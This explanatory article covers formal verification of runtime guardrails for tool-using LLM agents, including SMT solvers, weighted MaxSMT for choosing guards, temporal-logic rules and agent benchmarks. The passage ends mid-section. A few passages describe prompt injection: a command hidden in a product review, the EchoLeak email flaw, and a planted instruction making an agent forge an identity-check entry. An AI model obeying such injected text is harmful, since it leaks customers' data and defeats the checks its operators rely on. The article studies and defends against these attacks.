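# Formal verification of runtime guardrails for tool-using LLM agents

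## Agents, guardrails and solvers: the background

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that uses an LLM to carry out a task by calling tools, which are functions that do things like send mail, move money or change a database record. A runtime guardrail is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or changes a proposed action while the agent runs. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a system obeys a stated rule in every case the proof covers. Engineers have long applied it to chips and safety-critical software. Researchers who apply it to agents concentrate on the guardrail, because nobody can currently prove much about what an LLM will write.

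### How an agent acts

The model acts on outside systems, such as a mail server or a payment system, only through ordinary software that runs functions for it. The developer includes a list of tools in the text that the model reads, with each tool's name, description and arguments. When a user asks for something, the model writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one function with particular arguments. The software runs the requested function and adds the result, as text, to what the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final reply. *AgentLTL* (2026) traces this way of working to ReAct, a 2023 method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

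Take an online shop's assistant that can look up a customer's record, issue a refund and send an email. The shop wants three rules to hold:

- R1: The assistant checks a customer's identity before it looks up that customer's record.
- R2: Refunds to one customer stay within a daily cap, say 200 euros.
- R3: No private data goes to an address that the shop has not approved.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works with a near relative of this shop, an assistant for email and payments under similar rules.

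Suppose customer 17 writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for 40 euros back. The model writes a call to the refund function with the customer's number and the amount. The call is well formed, since the function and the customer exist and 40 is a number, but whether the shop permits the refund depends on what customer 17 has already received today. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail written in Lean 4 (a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs), starts from this distinction between a well-formed action and a permitted one. Permission may depend on the state of the database, on earlier actions, on what the user has seen, or on whether the agent has already tried the same operation. The model therefore only proposes a change of state, and a separate program decides whether to admit it.

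### Where a check can sit

Developers put safeguards at several points of the loop. The easiest to add is a sentence in the prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the conversation begins. An input filter scans the user's message or a fetched web page and tries to block attacks before they reach the model. A check before the call examines the function's name and arguments, so it can stop a refund before the money is sent. A check after the call examines the result and can remove a card number from a customer record before the model sees it, but it runs too late to stop a refund. A filter on the final reply examines only what the assistant tells the user, and in the kettle case the refund may already have been paid by then.

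*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a similar map, organized by the stages of an agent's working cycle. It places input filters at perception, logical checks of the plan at planning, and permission gates and sandboxes at action, with tamper-evident logs throughout. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) objects that many such techniques constrain the model or a single action but guarantee nothing about the effects on outside systems. This objection holds for R2, because a check that reads only the refund call, and not the payment system's total, cannot determine whether 40 euros is too much.

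A gate is a guardrail that decides whether to allow a tool call before the call takes effect. Formal work on enforcement favours gates because refusing a call at that point leaves nothing to undo.

### Why the prompt guarantees nothing

Suppose the shop enforces R2 only by writing it into the prompt. An LLM picks each piece of text from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. The instruction shifts that distribution and may make a forbidden refund very unlikely, but telling the model "never" doesn't guarantee that the probability is zero.

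The instruction also competes with everything else in the same text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that LLMs operate directly on text and lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in a product review, such as one to forward the last ten orders to some address, and waiting for the assistant to fetch the review. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Qi and colleagues cite a real case, the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (since patched), through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without a click from the user. Better training can lower the success rate of such attacks, but it does not prove that they cannot succeed.

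A rule can fail even when no attacker is present. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies silent violations, in which a tool accepts a call that the policy forbids, leaving the database in a state from which the task can no longer succeed. Gates at the action boundary stopped some of these violations, so agents completed more tasks.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) observes that once a gate enforces a rule in code, a developer can delete that rule from the prompt, which may help the model follow the remaining ones. Keeping the rule in the prompt can still be useful, because it can help the agent take the right step at once instead of first running into an error.

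### Proving, watching, preventing

Verification before deployment means proving, from a description of a system, that none of its possible runs breaks a rule. For the shop, one could prove that the code in front of the refund function never lets a day's refunds total more than 200 euros, whatever calls arrive and in whatever order. The proof applies only to the system as described. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor reads the record of one run and reports whether it breaks the rule. In runtime enforcement, a gate prevents the step that would break the rule. One can combine verification before deployment with runtime enforcement by proving in advance that a gate will enforce its rule at run time.

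Researchers use the terms for runtime checks loosely. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that observe and report from those that intervene, and note that the papers they survey commonly call both "runtime monitoring". Their category of runtime verification includes checks made before each action. Of the 38 studies in their survey, 15 check a plan or program before execution, 8 check at run time and 6 check afterwards; the rest have no defined time for checking.

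*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on recorded runs, without running any agent. If the monitor fires on a recorded refund, a gate with the same rule would have blocked that refund. The recording can't show what the agent would have tried next, because in the recording the refund went through. Kekatos and colleagues explicitly leave that question to later work.

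### Policies, traces and what a gate has to deliver

A policy is the set of rules that an agent's actions must obey. A trace is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls and their results, and it is the thing against which one checks the policy. *Soteria* (2026) writes a trace as a list of triples:

σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩

Here aᵢ is the i-th tool called, xᵢ its arguments and rᵢ the result. *Soteria* gives each tool a precondition on its inputs, such as "the amount is positive", and uses separate formulas to constrain the trace as a whole. The triples omit the model's reasoning, so the rules can concern only what the agent did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, use "trace" more broadly, to include retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents, which suits their interest in audits.

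*AgentLTL* illustrates why one would judge an agent's trace and not only its answer. In its example, one agent searches, reads a file and then answers, while a second gives the same answer without looking anything up. A check that reads only the final replies cannot tell the two apart, but a rule that a search must precede the answer can.

The rules that a gate can enforce are mostly safety properties. When a trace violates a safety property, the violation shows at some finite point and cannot be undone later. R2 is a safety property because once a refund brings the day's total to 210 euros, nothing the assistant does afterwards can make the trace compliant again. Ray calls the part of the trace up to such a point a bad prefix. The rule "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email" is different. The email may still come as long as the run may continue, so a gate cannot detect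 a violation at any point.

Ray defines a gate as a computable function. Its inputs are the effects so far, the proposed action and any scores from classifiers; its output is to allow the action, block it or substitute another. Two properties then say what a good gate does:

- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never violate the formal policy.
- Transparency: if the proposed run obeys the policy, the gate alters nothing in it, at any step.

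Either is trivial to achieve alone. A gate that blocks every call is sound, and a gate that allows every call is transparent.

Soundness is relative to the policy as written. If a programmer types 2,000 where the shop meant 200, a sound gate will let 2,000 euros through. Soundness is also relative to the information the gate receives. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves soundness for a monitor of this type without assuming anything about the LLM, which may be confused, hijacked or hostile. The proof does assume that every effect passes through the monitor and that the software in front of the monitor translates each action into the right events. One tool call may have several effects, as when the agent fetches a web address, and the monitor has to receive each of them. If the agent had a second route to the payment system that bypassed the monitor, the shop would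 be unprotected even though the theorem still held.

### Asking a solver

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether a formula about numbers, strings or other data is satisfiable, given the rules for each kind of data, called its theory. Programs that solve this problem are called SMT solvers, and the most widely used is Z3, from Microsoft Research.

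To check a tool call, one asks the solver whether the facts can hold while the rule is broken. Say that customer 17 has already had 180 euros today and the assistant proposes 40 more. With ∧ for "and", the query is:

spent = 180 ∧ v = 40 ∧ spent + v > 200

The last part is the negation of R2. All three parts can be true together, so the solver returns "satisfiable" and the gate blocks the call. With v = 15, the total would be 195 and no values would satisfy the formula, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable" and the gate would allow the refund. Ray handles caps this way, with a separate counter for each recipient and day, and takes the day from a trusted clock so that the agent cannot choose it.

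Nobody needs a solver to add 180 and 40. It becomes useful when values are open. Imagine that the programmer misread R2 and wrote a gate that allows any single refund of at most 200 euros. To test the gate for all amounts at once, one asks:

0 ≤ spent ≤ 200 ∧ 0 < v ≤ 200 ∧ spent + v > 200

The solver finds this satisfiable and supplies values, such as spent = 180 and v = 40, that give the programmer a counterexample. If the programmer replaces the faulty condition v ≤ 200 with spent + v ≤ 200, the formula becomes unsatisfiable, which means that a permitted refund never takes a compliant total past the cap. Because the total starts each day at zero, it follows by induction that it stays within the cap after any number of refunds, provided that the counter is accurate and the gate handles one refund at a time.

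The solver has two components. The first treats each comparison in the formula as a true-or-false variable and searches for a combination of values that satisfies the formula's logical structure. The second uses the laws of arithmetic to check whether the comparisons can have those values at the same time. If they cannot, the first component rules out that combination and continues searching.

A solver may return "unknown" or run out of time on some formulas, such as those that multiply unknown whole numbers, and a sound gate must block the action when this happens. Contradictory facts can also make a gate allow an action wrongly. If one record puts today's refunds at 180 euros and another puts them at 120, no values satisfy both, so the whole query is unsatisfiable, and a gate that doesn't check for contradictions will treat that result as permission. To prevent this, the gate should run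 a separate query on the facts alone and rely on the answer about the rule only if that query is satisfiable.

Weighted MaxSMT, an extension of SMT, requires some constraints to hold and sets a penalty for violating each of the others. The solver minimises the total penalty, so it can be used to choose guardrails as well as to check tool calls.

### Rules about order

R1 concerns order, for which logicians have a dedicated notation. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and time. In it, R1 reads:

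□ ∀c ( lookup(c) → ◆ verified(c) )

The box means "at every point of the trace", ∀c means "for every customer c", the arrow means "only if", and the diamond means "at some earlier point, or now". So whenever the assistant looks up a customer, the trace must already contain an identity check for that same customer. Without the repeated c, a check on Anna would allow the assistant to look up Ben.

This formula refers only to the past, so a gate can decide it at the moment of the call. The gate doesn't need to reread the trace, because it keeps a set of verified customers, adds to the set when an identity check succeeds, and consults the set at each lookup. Metric versions of the logic, which include clocks, can also require the check to be no more than half an hour old. Other versions refer to the future, and the survey by Dantas and colleagues adopts a variant for finite traces because an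 agent's plan ends.

Kekatos and colleagues use formulas of the same form, which require an approval before a destructive action. They applied them to STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a chain of individually harmless calls causes harm. In one chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, obtains confirmation for a deletion, and deletes. The monitor ignores the two read-only calls and raises no alert because an approval precedes the destructive action. In another chain, the agent exports data without any approval, and the monitor flags it. This generic formula requires only that some approval appear earlier in the chain, so an approval for one file would also allow the agent to delete a different one later. Tying the approval to the object prevents this, if the trace records which object the user approved.

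Some component must also write "verified" into the trace. If the agent can write this entry, a planted instruction can make it write a false one, and the formula will then hold on a false trace. In the shop, the entry should come from the sign-in service. *LEANGUARD* likewise ties each proposed call to trusted evidence before evaluating the policy.

### The rule that depends on meaning

R1 and R2 concern structured data: customer numbers, amounts, dates and function names. Software can read these exactly and then apply logical rules to them. Only part of R3 works this way. Software can look up whether an address is on the approved list, but whether an email contains private data depends on what its text means. A pattern that catches sixteen digits resembling a card number will miss "the lady at the yellow house on Mill Lane has started chemotherapy again", which contains private data about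 her health and home but no number or surname.

A condition such as "this message contains private data" is a semantic predicate. A formula can include it as a yes-or-no variable p, and the solver will reason correctly about p:

send(to, body) ∧ to ∉ approved ∧ p

But no theory of arithmetic or strings can determine the value of p. A judge, a classifier or a second language model has to read the text and supply the value, and it sometimes gets it wrong. Ray likewise separates the policies that exact predicates can settle from the one that depends on "contains PII" (personally identifiable information). Kekatos and colleagues exclude policies on the meaning of free text from the scope of their monitor.

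### The test environments

Most experiments that run agents use a few public benchmarks. In τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has tools that change a database and must follow a written policy. The benchmark scores the outcome by checking the database and the information the customer received, and it repeats tasks to measure how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts.

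*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom help desk where the simulated customer also has tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a mock phone when the agent asks. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks.

AgentDojo tests how agents handle injected instructions. It has 97 realistic tasks set in an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Code, rather than another language model, checks the final state to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

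AIMS's *tau2-bench* page, in a catalogue kept at Stanford, lists the customer-service benchmark as saturated, meaning that leading models score too near the top for it to separate them. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adds banking and voice tasks and corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Guardrail results from before and after those corrections are therefore not strictly comparable.

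## Choosing guardrails with weighted MaxSMT

The online shop can enforce its rules in more than one way. To keep private data away from unapproved addresses (R3), it could block all mail to those addresses or have an employee read each outgoing message. Blocking also stops harmless messages, while employee review costs money and makes customers wait. Installing every available check would bring all these drawbacks at once. The shop wants a combination of guards that enforces every rule with the lowest total penalty for such drawbacks. If it states this as a weighted MaxSMT problem, a solver can find such a combination and prove that no other has a lower penalty.

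### Hard and soft formulas

A weighted MaxSMT problem consists of a set H of hard formulas and a list of soft formulas F₁, …, Fₙ, each with a positive weight wᵢ. An assignment M gives every variable a value. The task is to find an M that

minimises Σ { wᵢ : Fᵢ is false under M }, subject to every formula in H being true under M.

Bjørner and Phan, in *νZ* (2014), define weighted MaxSMT as finding the set of soft formulas with the greatest total weight that can all hold together with H. This is equivalent to minimising the total weight of the broken soft formulas, because the weights of all the soft formulas have a fixed sum. νZ is the part of Z3 that handles optimisation. If the formulas contain only true-or-false variables, the problem is called MaxSAT.

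Hard formulas have no weight. A solution must satisfy all of them, even if violating one would reduce the total weight of violated soft formulas.

### Five guards for the shop

Suppose the shop is considering five guards and has given each a weight that combines the staff time it takes with the inconvenience it causes customers. The weights are invented for this example.

| Guard | What it does | Cost |
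|---|---|---|
| g1 | Checks identity before a record lookup | 1 |
| g2 | Blocks mail to addresses outside the approved list | 4 |
| g3 | Holds each email until an employee approves it | 6 |
| g4 | Holds each refund until an employee approves it | 5 |
| g5 | Blocks refunds above an automatic cap | 2 |

Each name doubles as a variable that is true if the shop installs the guard. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the hard formulas are:

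- g1, since no other guard enforces the identity rule R1.
- g4 ∨ g5, since either guard enforces the refund limit R2.
- g2 ∨ g3, since either guard enforces R3.
- ¬(g3 ∧ g4), since the shop has one reviewer, who cannot handle both queues.

The soft formulas are ¬g1, ¬g2, ¬g3, ¬g4 and ¬g5. Each expresses the wish to leave a guard out, and its weight is the guard's cost. In Z3's input language, using the command for soft constraints that Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein (2015), in *νZ*, describe, the whole problem reads:

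```
(declare-const g1 Bool) (declare-const g2 Bool)
(declare-const g3 Bool) (declare-const g4 Bool)
(declare-const g5 Bool)
(assert g1)
(assert (or g4 g5))
(assert (or g2 g3))
(assert (not (and g3 g4)))
(assert-soft (not g1) :weight 1)
(assert-soft (not g2) :weight 4)
(assert-soft (not g3) :weight 6)
(assert-soft (not g4) :weight 5)
(assert-soft (not g5) :weight 2)
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The optimum is g1, g2 and g5, at a cost of 7. Replacing the allow-list with human approval of mail raises the cost to 9, and replacing the refund cap with human approval of refunds raises it to 10. Replacing both would raise it to 12, but this isn't feasible with only one reviewer. Adding more guards only increases the cost.

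Omitting a weight from such a file can change the answer without warning. According to *Arithmetical Optimization*, a page of Microsoft's Z3 documentation, a soft constraint without a stated weight gets weight 1. If the programmer forgot the 6 for g3, the solver would choose human approval of mail and report a penalty of 4.

The solver also does not check whether the hard formulas describe the guards correctly, so showing that each guard works is a separate task. With g2 ∨ g3, the shop asserts that either guard is enough for R3, but nothing in the file proves it. The proof for g2 is short, because if no mail reaches an unapproved address, no private data reaches one by mail. For g5, the shop can use an inductive argument about the running total of refunds. For g3 and g4, it has to rely on an employee paying attention.

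### How the solver reaches the optimum

Five guards have only 32 combinations, so all of them can be listed. Forty guards have over a trillion, so solvers use methods that avoid listing them all. Z3's default method is the MaxRes algorithm, according to Microsoft's *Advanced Topics*. MaxRes uses unsatisfiable cores, which are subsets of constraints that cannot all hold together.

The solver first checks whether all the formulas can be satisfied together, which here means satisfying the hard formulas with no guards. They can't, so the solver extracts an unsatisfiable core. Suppose the core is ¬g1, which contradicts the hard formula g1. Every solution must then violate ¬g1, so the lower bound on the total weight of violated soft formulas rises from 0 to 1. The solver drops ¬g1 and checks again.

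The next core is ¬g2 together with ¬g3, because the shop needs at least one of the two mail guards. The smaller of their weights is 4, which raises the lower bound to 5. The solver cannot just delete both formulas, since a shop that installs both guards should incur both penalties. Instead, it subtracts 4 from each weight, which leaves ¬g3 with a weight of 2, and adds a new soft formula, ¬g2 ∨ ¬g3, with weight 4, which is false only if the shop installs both guards. The total penalties therefore stay the same: 4 for g2 alone, which the lower bound already includes, 4 + 2 = 6 for g3 alone, and 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 for both.

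The last core consists of ¬g4 and ¬g5. The cheaper refund guard costs 2, so the lower bound reaches 7. After the same adjustment, the solver can satisfy the hard formulas and all the remaining soft ones with g1, g2 and g5 installed. These guards cost 7, which equals the lower bound, so no cheaper set exists. A person can check this proof by hand by confirming that the shop must spend at least 1 on identity, 4 on mail and 2 on refunds.

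Larger cores need more replacement formulas. For a core of three formulas with equal weights, Bjørner and Phan replace F₁, F₂ and F₃ with two new ones:

F₂ ∨ F₁ and F₃ ∨ (F₁ ∧ F₂)

If only one of the original three is false, both new formulas are true. If two are false, one new formula is false, and if all three are false, both new ones are false. So the number of false formulas always drops by exactly one, which is already included in the lower bound. Bjørner and Phan prove this for cores of any size. They handle unequal weights by splitting off the smallest weight, as in the mail example.

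Z3 also includes WMax, which finds a set of guards that obeys every hard rule, then repeatedly looks for one with a lower total penalty until none exists. In the shop, it might find sets with penalties of 13, then 9, then 7. If time runs out, WMax can still leave a set the shop could install, though its penalty may be higher than necessary, whereas the basic form of MaxRes leaves only a lower bound on the penalty. However, WMax does badly on most large competition problems, and MaxRes is much faster on them.

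In tests by Bjørner and colleagues, νZ solved 361 of 410 weighted industrial problems from the 2014 MaxSAT competition, taking between half a second and half an hour on each. On one user's path-finding problems, it needed up to 36 seconds with about 3,000 clauses and timed out with about 30,000. Even half an hour would be acceptable for the shop, because it chooses its guards before deployment rather than running the optimiser at each tool call.

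### Why a safety rule should not be a weight

Suppose the shop decides that R3 is important but not absolute, and turns g2 ∨ g3 into a soft formula with weight 3. The lowest weight of any mail guard is 4, so violating R3 now adds less to the total than satisfying it. The optimum becomes g1 and g5, with a total of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and no guard checks the assistant's mail. This is the correct solution for the weights the shop chose.

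A higher weight on R3 would restore the priority. The penalties for using all five guards add up to 18, so if the penalty for breaking R3 is above 18, any permitted set that obeys R3 has a lower total penalty than any set that breaks it. A weight above 4 would be enough here, but finding that threshold requires working out the lowest-penalty way to comply, whereas 18 is a simple sum.

Even so, a large weight is a poor substitute for a hard formula. Anyone who later adds a heavily weighted guard has to recalculate the penalties. If the shop has two such rules, the solver may violate one to satisfy the other. And if no set of guards can satisfy R3, the solver still returns a set, and only the high total penalty shows the violation.

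Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, built a guardrail in which every rule has a weight and none is absolute. It filters the text that goes into or comes out of an LLM. Classifiers first estimate the probability that the text belongs to categories such as self-harm, and rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe" connect the categories to an overall verdict. One version combines the two in a Markov logic network, a statistical model that gives a score to every possible combination μ of true and false values:

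F(μ) = P(μ) · exp( Σ { wᵢ : μ satisfies rule i } )

Here P(μ) is the probability of the combination according to the classifiers alone. To get the probability that the text is unsafe, R²-Guard adds up the scores of all combinations in which "unsafe" is true and divides by the sum of all scores.

In an invented example, the classifiers give probabilities of 0.9 for "self-harm" and 0.4 for "unsafe", and the rule that links them has weight 2. The formula raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.4 to about 0.75. The combination "self-harm but not unsafe", which breaks the rule, still has a probability of about 0.14. A higher weight would lower this probability, but no finite weight would make it zero.

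The logarithm of the score is log P(μ) plus the weights of the satisfied rules, so the highest-scoring combination solves a weighted MaxSAT problem in which the rules and the classifiers' estimates are all soft constraints. R²-Guard compares the summed probability with a threshold instead of searching for that combination.

This approach improved the filter. Kang and Li measured how well it separated safe from unsafe text on six benchmarks, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. R²-Guard averaged 0.869, compared with 0.816 for taking the highest score from the same classifiers without the rules. On prompts that attackers had altered to evade filters, R²-Guard caught about 99 percent on average, and the classifiers alone caught about 75 percent. That test contained only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged too much would also score well. Weights make sense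 for this task because classifier scores are uncertain evidence. They aren't needed when a gate can look up a recorded fact, such as whether customer 17 has passed an identity check.

### When the rules conflict

Suppose the shop's marketing department now demands that customers outside the approved list get their mail without delay. The allow-list would block this mail and human approval would delay it, so the demand adds two hard formulas, ¬g2 and ¬g3. Together they contradict g2 ∨ g3, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and proposes no guards.

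The solver can also return the core: g2 ∨ g3, ¬g2 and ¬g3. The identity check, the refund rule and the single reviewer are not in it, so the shop can see which formulas conflict. To get a readable core, the programmer has to label each hard formula, and Microsoft documents a command for this in the optimiser's Java interface. A core shows one conflict, and others may remain after the shop repairs it, so the programmer should run the solver again after each change.

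A person then has to decide which constraint to relax. The shop can drop the marketing demand or weaken R3. It can also enforce R3 another way, such as with a text classifier that searches outgoing mail for private data, but the rule would then be only as reliable as the classifier. The shop could instead make the marketing demand soft. With a weight of 10 on "neither g2 nor g3", the solver would again choose g1, g2 and g5 and report a total penalty of 17. R3 would stay in force, and the shop would see how much convenience it gives up to keep it.

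A solver result of "unknown" or a timeout does not prove that the rules conflict. A team that already has working guards should keep them until a solver run finishes.

### Constraints with numbers

The formulas so far contain only true-or-false variables, so a MaxSAT solver could handle them. Now suppose the shop also limits its total refunds to 5,000 euros a day, and its payment system accepts at most 100 refunds a day. Let c be the largest single refund that g5 allows. In the worst case, all 100 refunds are as large as the cap permits, so if the shop installs g5, c must satisfy:

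g5 → 100·c ≤ 5000

This forces a cap of at most 50 euros. If the programmer adds a command to maximise c and requires g5, the solver returns 50. This result relies on 100 being a firm maximum for the number of refunds per day. If it were only a forecast, 101 refunds of 50 euros in one day would break the limit even though every refund had passed the gate.

Arithmetic can also change which guards are best. Suppose the shop wants to allow refunds of 80 euros and adds the soft formula g5 → c ≥ 80, with weight 4. The automatic cap cannot exceed 50, so the old optimum, which includes g5, now has a penalty of 7 + 4 = 11. Human approval of refunds has no fixed cap, and g1, g2 and g4 have a total penalty of 10. The solver therefore replaces the automatic cap with approval by an employee, who must then watch the 5,000-euro total, because the formula for that total constrains only g5. The shop would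 have missed this change if it had chosen its guards before working out the cap.

### More than one objective

Adding up costs requires a common unit, and the shop may not have one. Suppose it measures staff hours per day and legitimate requests blocked per day, again with invented figures:

| Guards | Staff hours | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| g1, g2, g5 | 0 | 13 |
| g1, g2, g4 | 2 | 8 |
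| g1, g3, g5 | 3 | 5 |

A lexicographic objective ranks the measures and uses the lower-ranked one only to break ties. The solver chooses g1, g2 and g5 if staff hours come first, and g1, g3 and g5 if blocked requests do. According to Microsoft's *Combining Objectives*, Z3 uses this method by default and gives priority to whichever objective the programmer declares first. Soft formulas with different tags count as separate objectives, so a programmer who tags mail costs and refund costs separately, even if only to organize the file, gives one strict priority over the other instead of adding them.

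With a Pareto objective, Z3 returns every set of guards for which no alternative is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. All three sets in the table qualify, so a person has to choose between them. Z3 can also minimise each measure independently. The best possible values are 0 hours and 5 blocked requests, but no single set achieves both.

A weighted sum can miss a reasonable compromise. If one staff hour is worth h blocked requests, the three sets have weighted totals of 13, 2h + 8 and 3h + 5, where lower is better. The middle set (g1, g2 and g4) beats the first only if h is below 2.5 and the last only if h is above 3, so no weight selects it. A Pareto search would list this set, which a shop might well prefer to either extreme.

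Weights can also rank preferences strictly. If each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, no combination of lower-ranked preferences can outweigh a higher-ranked one. Microsoft reports that Z3 detects this pattern and handles the highest weight first. Sebastiani and Trentin's *OPTIMATHSAT* describes another solver that offers similar combinations and can also minimise the largest of several costs, which would suit an organisation that wants to avoid placing a heavy burden on any one department.

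A lexicographic objective can also handle safety by ranking the rules above all costs, which avoids large penalty weights. But when the rules conflict, the solver still returns the set of guardrails that violates them least, so this ranking suits only rules that the shop would break to keep trading.

### Who sets the weights

Someone in the business has to decide what an hour of an employee's time is worth compared with a blocked email, probably more than once, because a solver cannot determine this. Bjørner and colleagues developed νZ with a warehouse management program in mind, which assigned shipments to trucks. Some constraints were strict. For example, frozen food needs a cooled truck and cannot travel with chemicals. The costs covered factors such as the number of trucks and the distance, and the developers expected users to revise these costs with experience.

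The weights need not be exact. In the shop's original problem, g2 remains the best mail guard as long as its weight is below 6, and g5 remains the best refund guard as long as its weight is below 5. Getting these comparisons right matters more than choosing exact weights. Summing the weights also assumes that they are independent. If an allow-list and a refund cap annoy customers more together than separately, the shop can add a soft formula ¬(g2 ∧ g5), weighted by the extra annoyance.

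Ordinary users struggle with such numbers. VeriPlan, an earlier planning tool by Lee, Wang and colleagues, had a slider for how strictly to apply each constraint, and users found it hard to pick a value and to see what it did. Their *U-Define* (2026) replaces the slider with two labels, hard and soft. The user writes constraints in ordinary language, and LLMs translate the hard ones into temporal logic, with a translation back into English for the user to approve. A model checker, a program that searches all possible behaviours of a formal model for violations, then checks a proposed plan against these rules. Another LLM rates the plan from one to five stars on the soft constraints.

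U-Define enforces hard rules less strictly than MaxSMT does. An LLM writes three plans, the model checker lists each plan's violations, and the tool shows the plan with the fewest violations first. If all three break a hard rule, the user still receives them, whereas a MaxSMT solver would never return any of them. The star ratings don't reflect the hard rules either, and one participant complained about a five-star plan that broke some of them.

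Lee and colleagues asked 12 people to plan a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the tool. Users found the full version, which had both hard and soft constraints, more useful and satisfying than versions with no constraints or only hard ones. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the version with only soft constraints, though users needed fewer rounds of correction with the full version. The study therefore supports adding soft constraints to hard ones more strongly than the reverse. With so few participants, it is weak evidence, and the ratings measure users' experience, not whether the plans obeyed the rules.

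Six professionals then used U-Define for tasks from their own work, such as building schedules and a graduation ceremony. They relied mainly on hard constraints, many of which did not fit temporal logic, for instance a budget of 3,500 dollars or a requirement for at least one faculty speaker. An SMT solver handles these sums and counts directly. The translation was also imperfect. On 36 rules from the first study, the translator's formulas had an average character-level similarity of 83 percent to the researchers' own. This does not measure the share of correct rules, since a formula can look almost right and mean something else. In one case, the translator kept the requirement that the cook get a snack but dropped the condition that this happen while cooking.

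If a language model makes the choice itself, it may apply preferences that nobody set. In *LLM Routing as Reasoning*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) studied routing, the choice of which LLM should answer a query. They gave an LLM a list of 25 OpenAI models, with names removed and 34 attributes such as price, and asked it for recommendations. They describe the task as weighted MaxSMT, in which a precise request ("cheaper output prices") becomes a hard constraint and a vague request ("a cheaper model") becomes a soft one. They examined whether the LLM's answers looked like solutions to such a problem, but did not run an external solver.

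In 18 runs with a stated preference, the LLM recommended only models that met the request. It found 93 percent of the suitable models when the request was precise and 80 percent when it was vague. Another 218 runs stated no preference, so a neutral answer would have been all of the models or none. The LLM recommended all of them in 107 runs and a subset in 111, and the subsets favoured the same eight models. Nguyen and colleagues predicted these choices well from six features, including long outputs and the ability to reason. They interpret the features as hidden weights. The pattern is good evidence of a stable bias, but it does not show that the LLM was optimising anything, since a simpler habit could produce the same choices. If the shop let an LLM select its guards, the selection could be biased in a similar way, and the shop would have no list of weights to inspect or correct.

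### When a language model writes the constraints

Alternatively, the LLM can write the constraints and leave the optimisation to a solver. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, tested this on 300 problems, which involved scheduling jobs, choosing sets that together cover all required items, or finding the largest group of points in a network with no two connected. The LLM wrote Python code that passed the constraints and preferences to RC2, an exact MaxSAT solver. The researchers accepted a result only if it obeyed every hard constraint and was optimal under their own reference encoding, which the LLM never saw.

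One example has six jobs for a single machine. Job 2 must run before job 1, and each job has a preferred deadline. When GPT-5.5 answered directly, it started job 1 at time 2 and job 2 at time 5, which breaks the hard rule. When it wrote constraints for the solver, the resulting schedule obeyed all the hard rules and missed one preferred deadline, which was for job 1 to start at time 0. No valid schedule could have met that deadline, because two other jobs have to run before job 1.

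None of the four LLMs solved any scheduling or network problems when answering directly, without a solver. When they planned the encoding first and then used the solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 59 percent of the scheduling problems and 87 percent of the covering problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 56 and 82 percent. Two smaller models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Coder, solved only 8 and 4 percent of the scheduling problems. Planning made Qwen3-Coder's results worse, since it had solved 22 percent without that step.

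RC2 is an exact solver, so when the code ran to completion but gave a wrong result, the error was in what the LLM had written. Preferences caused much of the difficulty. Gemini solved every network problem without added preferences, but only 40 to 44 percent with them. Orvalho and colleagues therefore claim optimality only for the constraints the LLM generated. If the LLM mistranslates one of the shop's rules, the solver will return guards that are provably optimal for a different policy.

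*Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* (Szeider, 2025) presents MCP Solver, which has an LLM build the constraints step by step. It offers several solvers, including Z3 and a MaxSAT solver, through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to tools. The program checks each new piece of code and immediately returns any errors. A second LLM reviews the final result. If the solver has returned "unsatisfiable", the reviewer looks for constraints that were not in the original problem. The shop would need a similar check, because a mistranslated rule can create a conflict that its policy does not contain. It should also make the encoding inaccessible to the assistant that the guards are meant to control.

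The MCP Solver handles whatever problem a user poses and does not place guardrails. A literature search found no published system that chooses an agent's guardrails by weighted MaxSMT and then tests them on running agents, though it may have missed recent work. Such a test would need measured weights rather than invented ones. Researchers could get them by running an agent on AgentDojo or τ²-Bench with one guard at a time and counting the legitimate tasks that each guard prevents. They could then run the agent with the chosen set of guards and check whether the guards together prevent about as many tasks as the sum of their individual counts.

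## Which policies a gate can enforce: the theorems

The hard formulas in the shop's optimisation problem assume that each guard enforces its rule. But some rules are impossible for any gate to enforce, because a gate has to decide on each action without information about what comes next. Computer scientists proved these limits for ordinary programs long before LLM agents existed, and most of their results carry over to tool calls.

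### Monitors that can only stop a program

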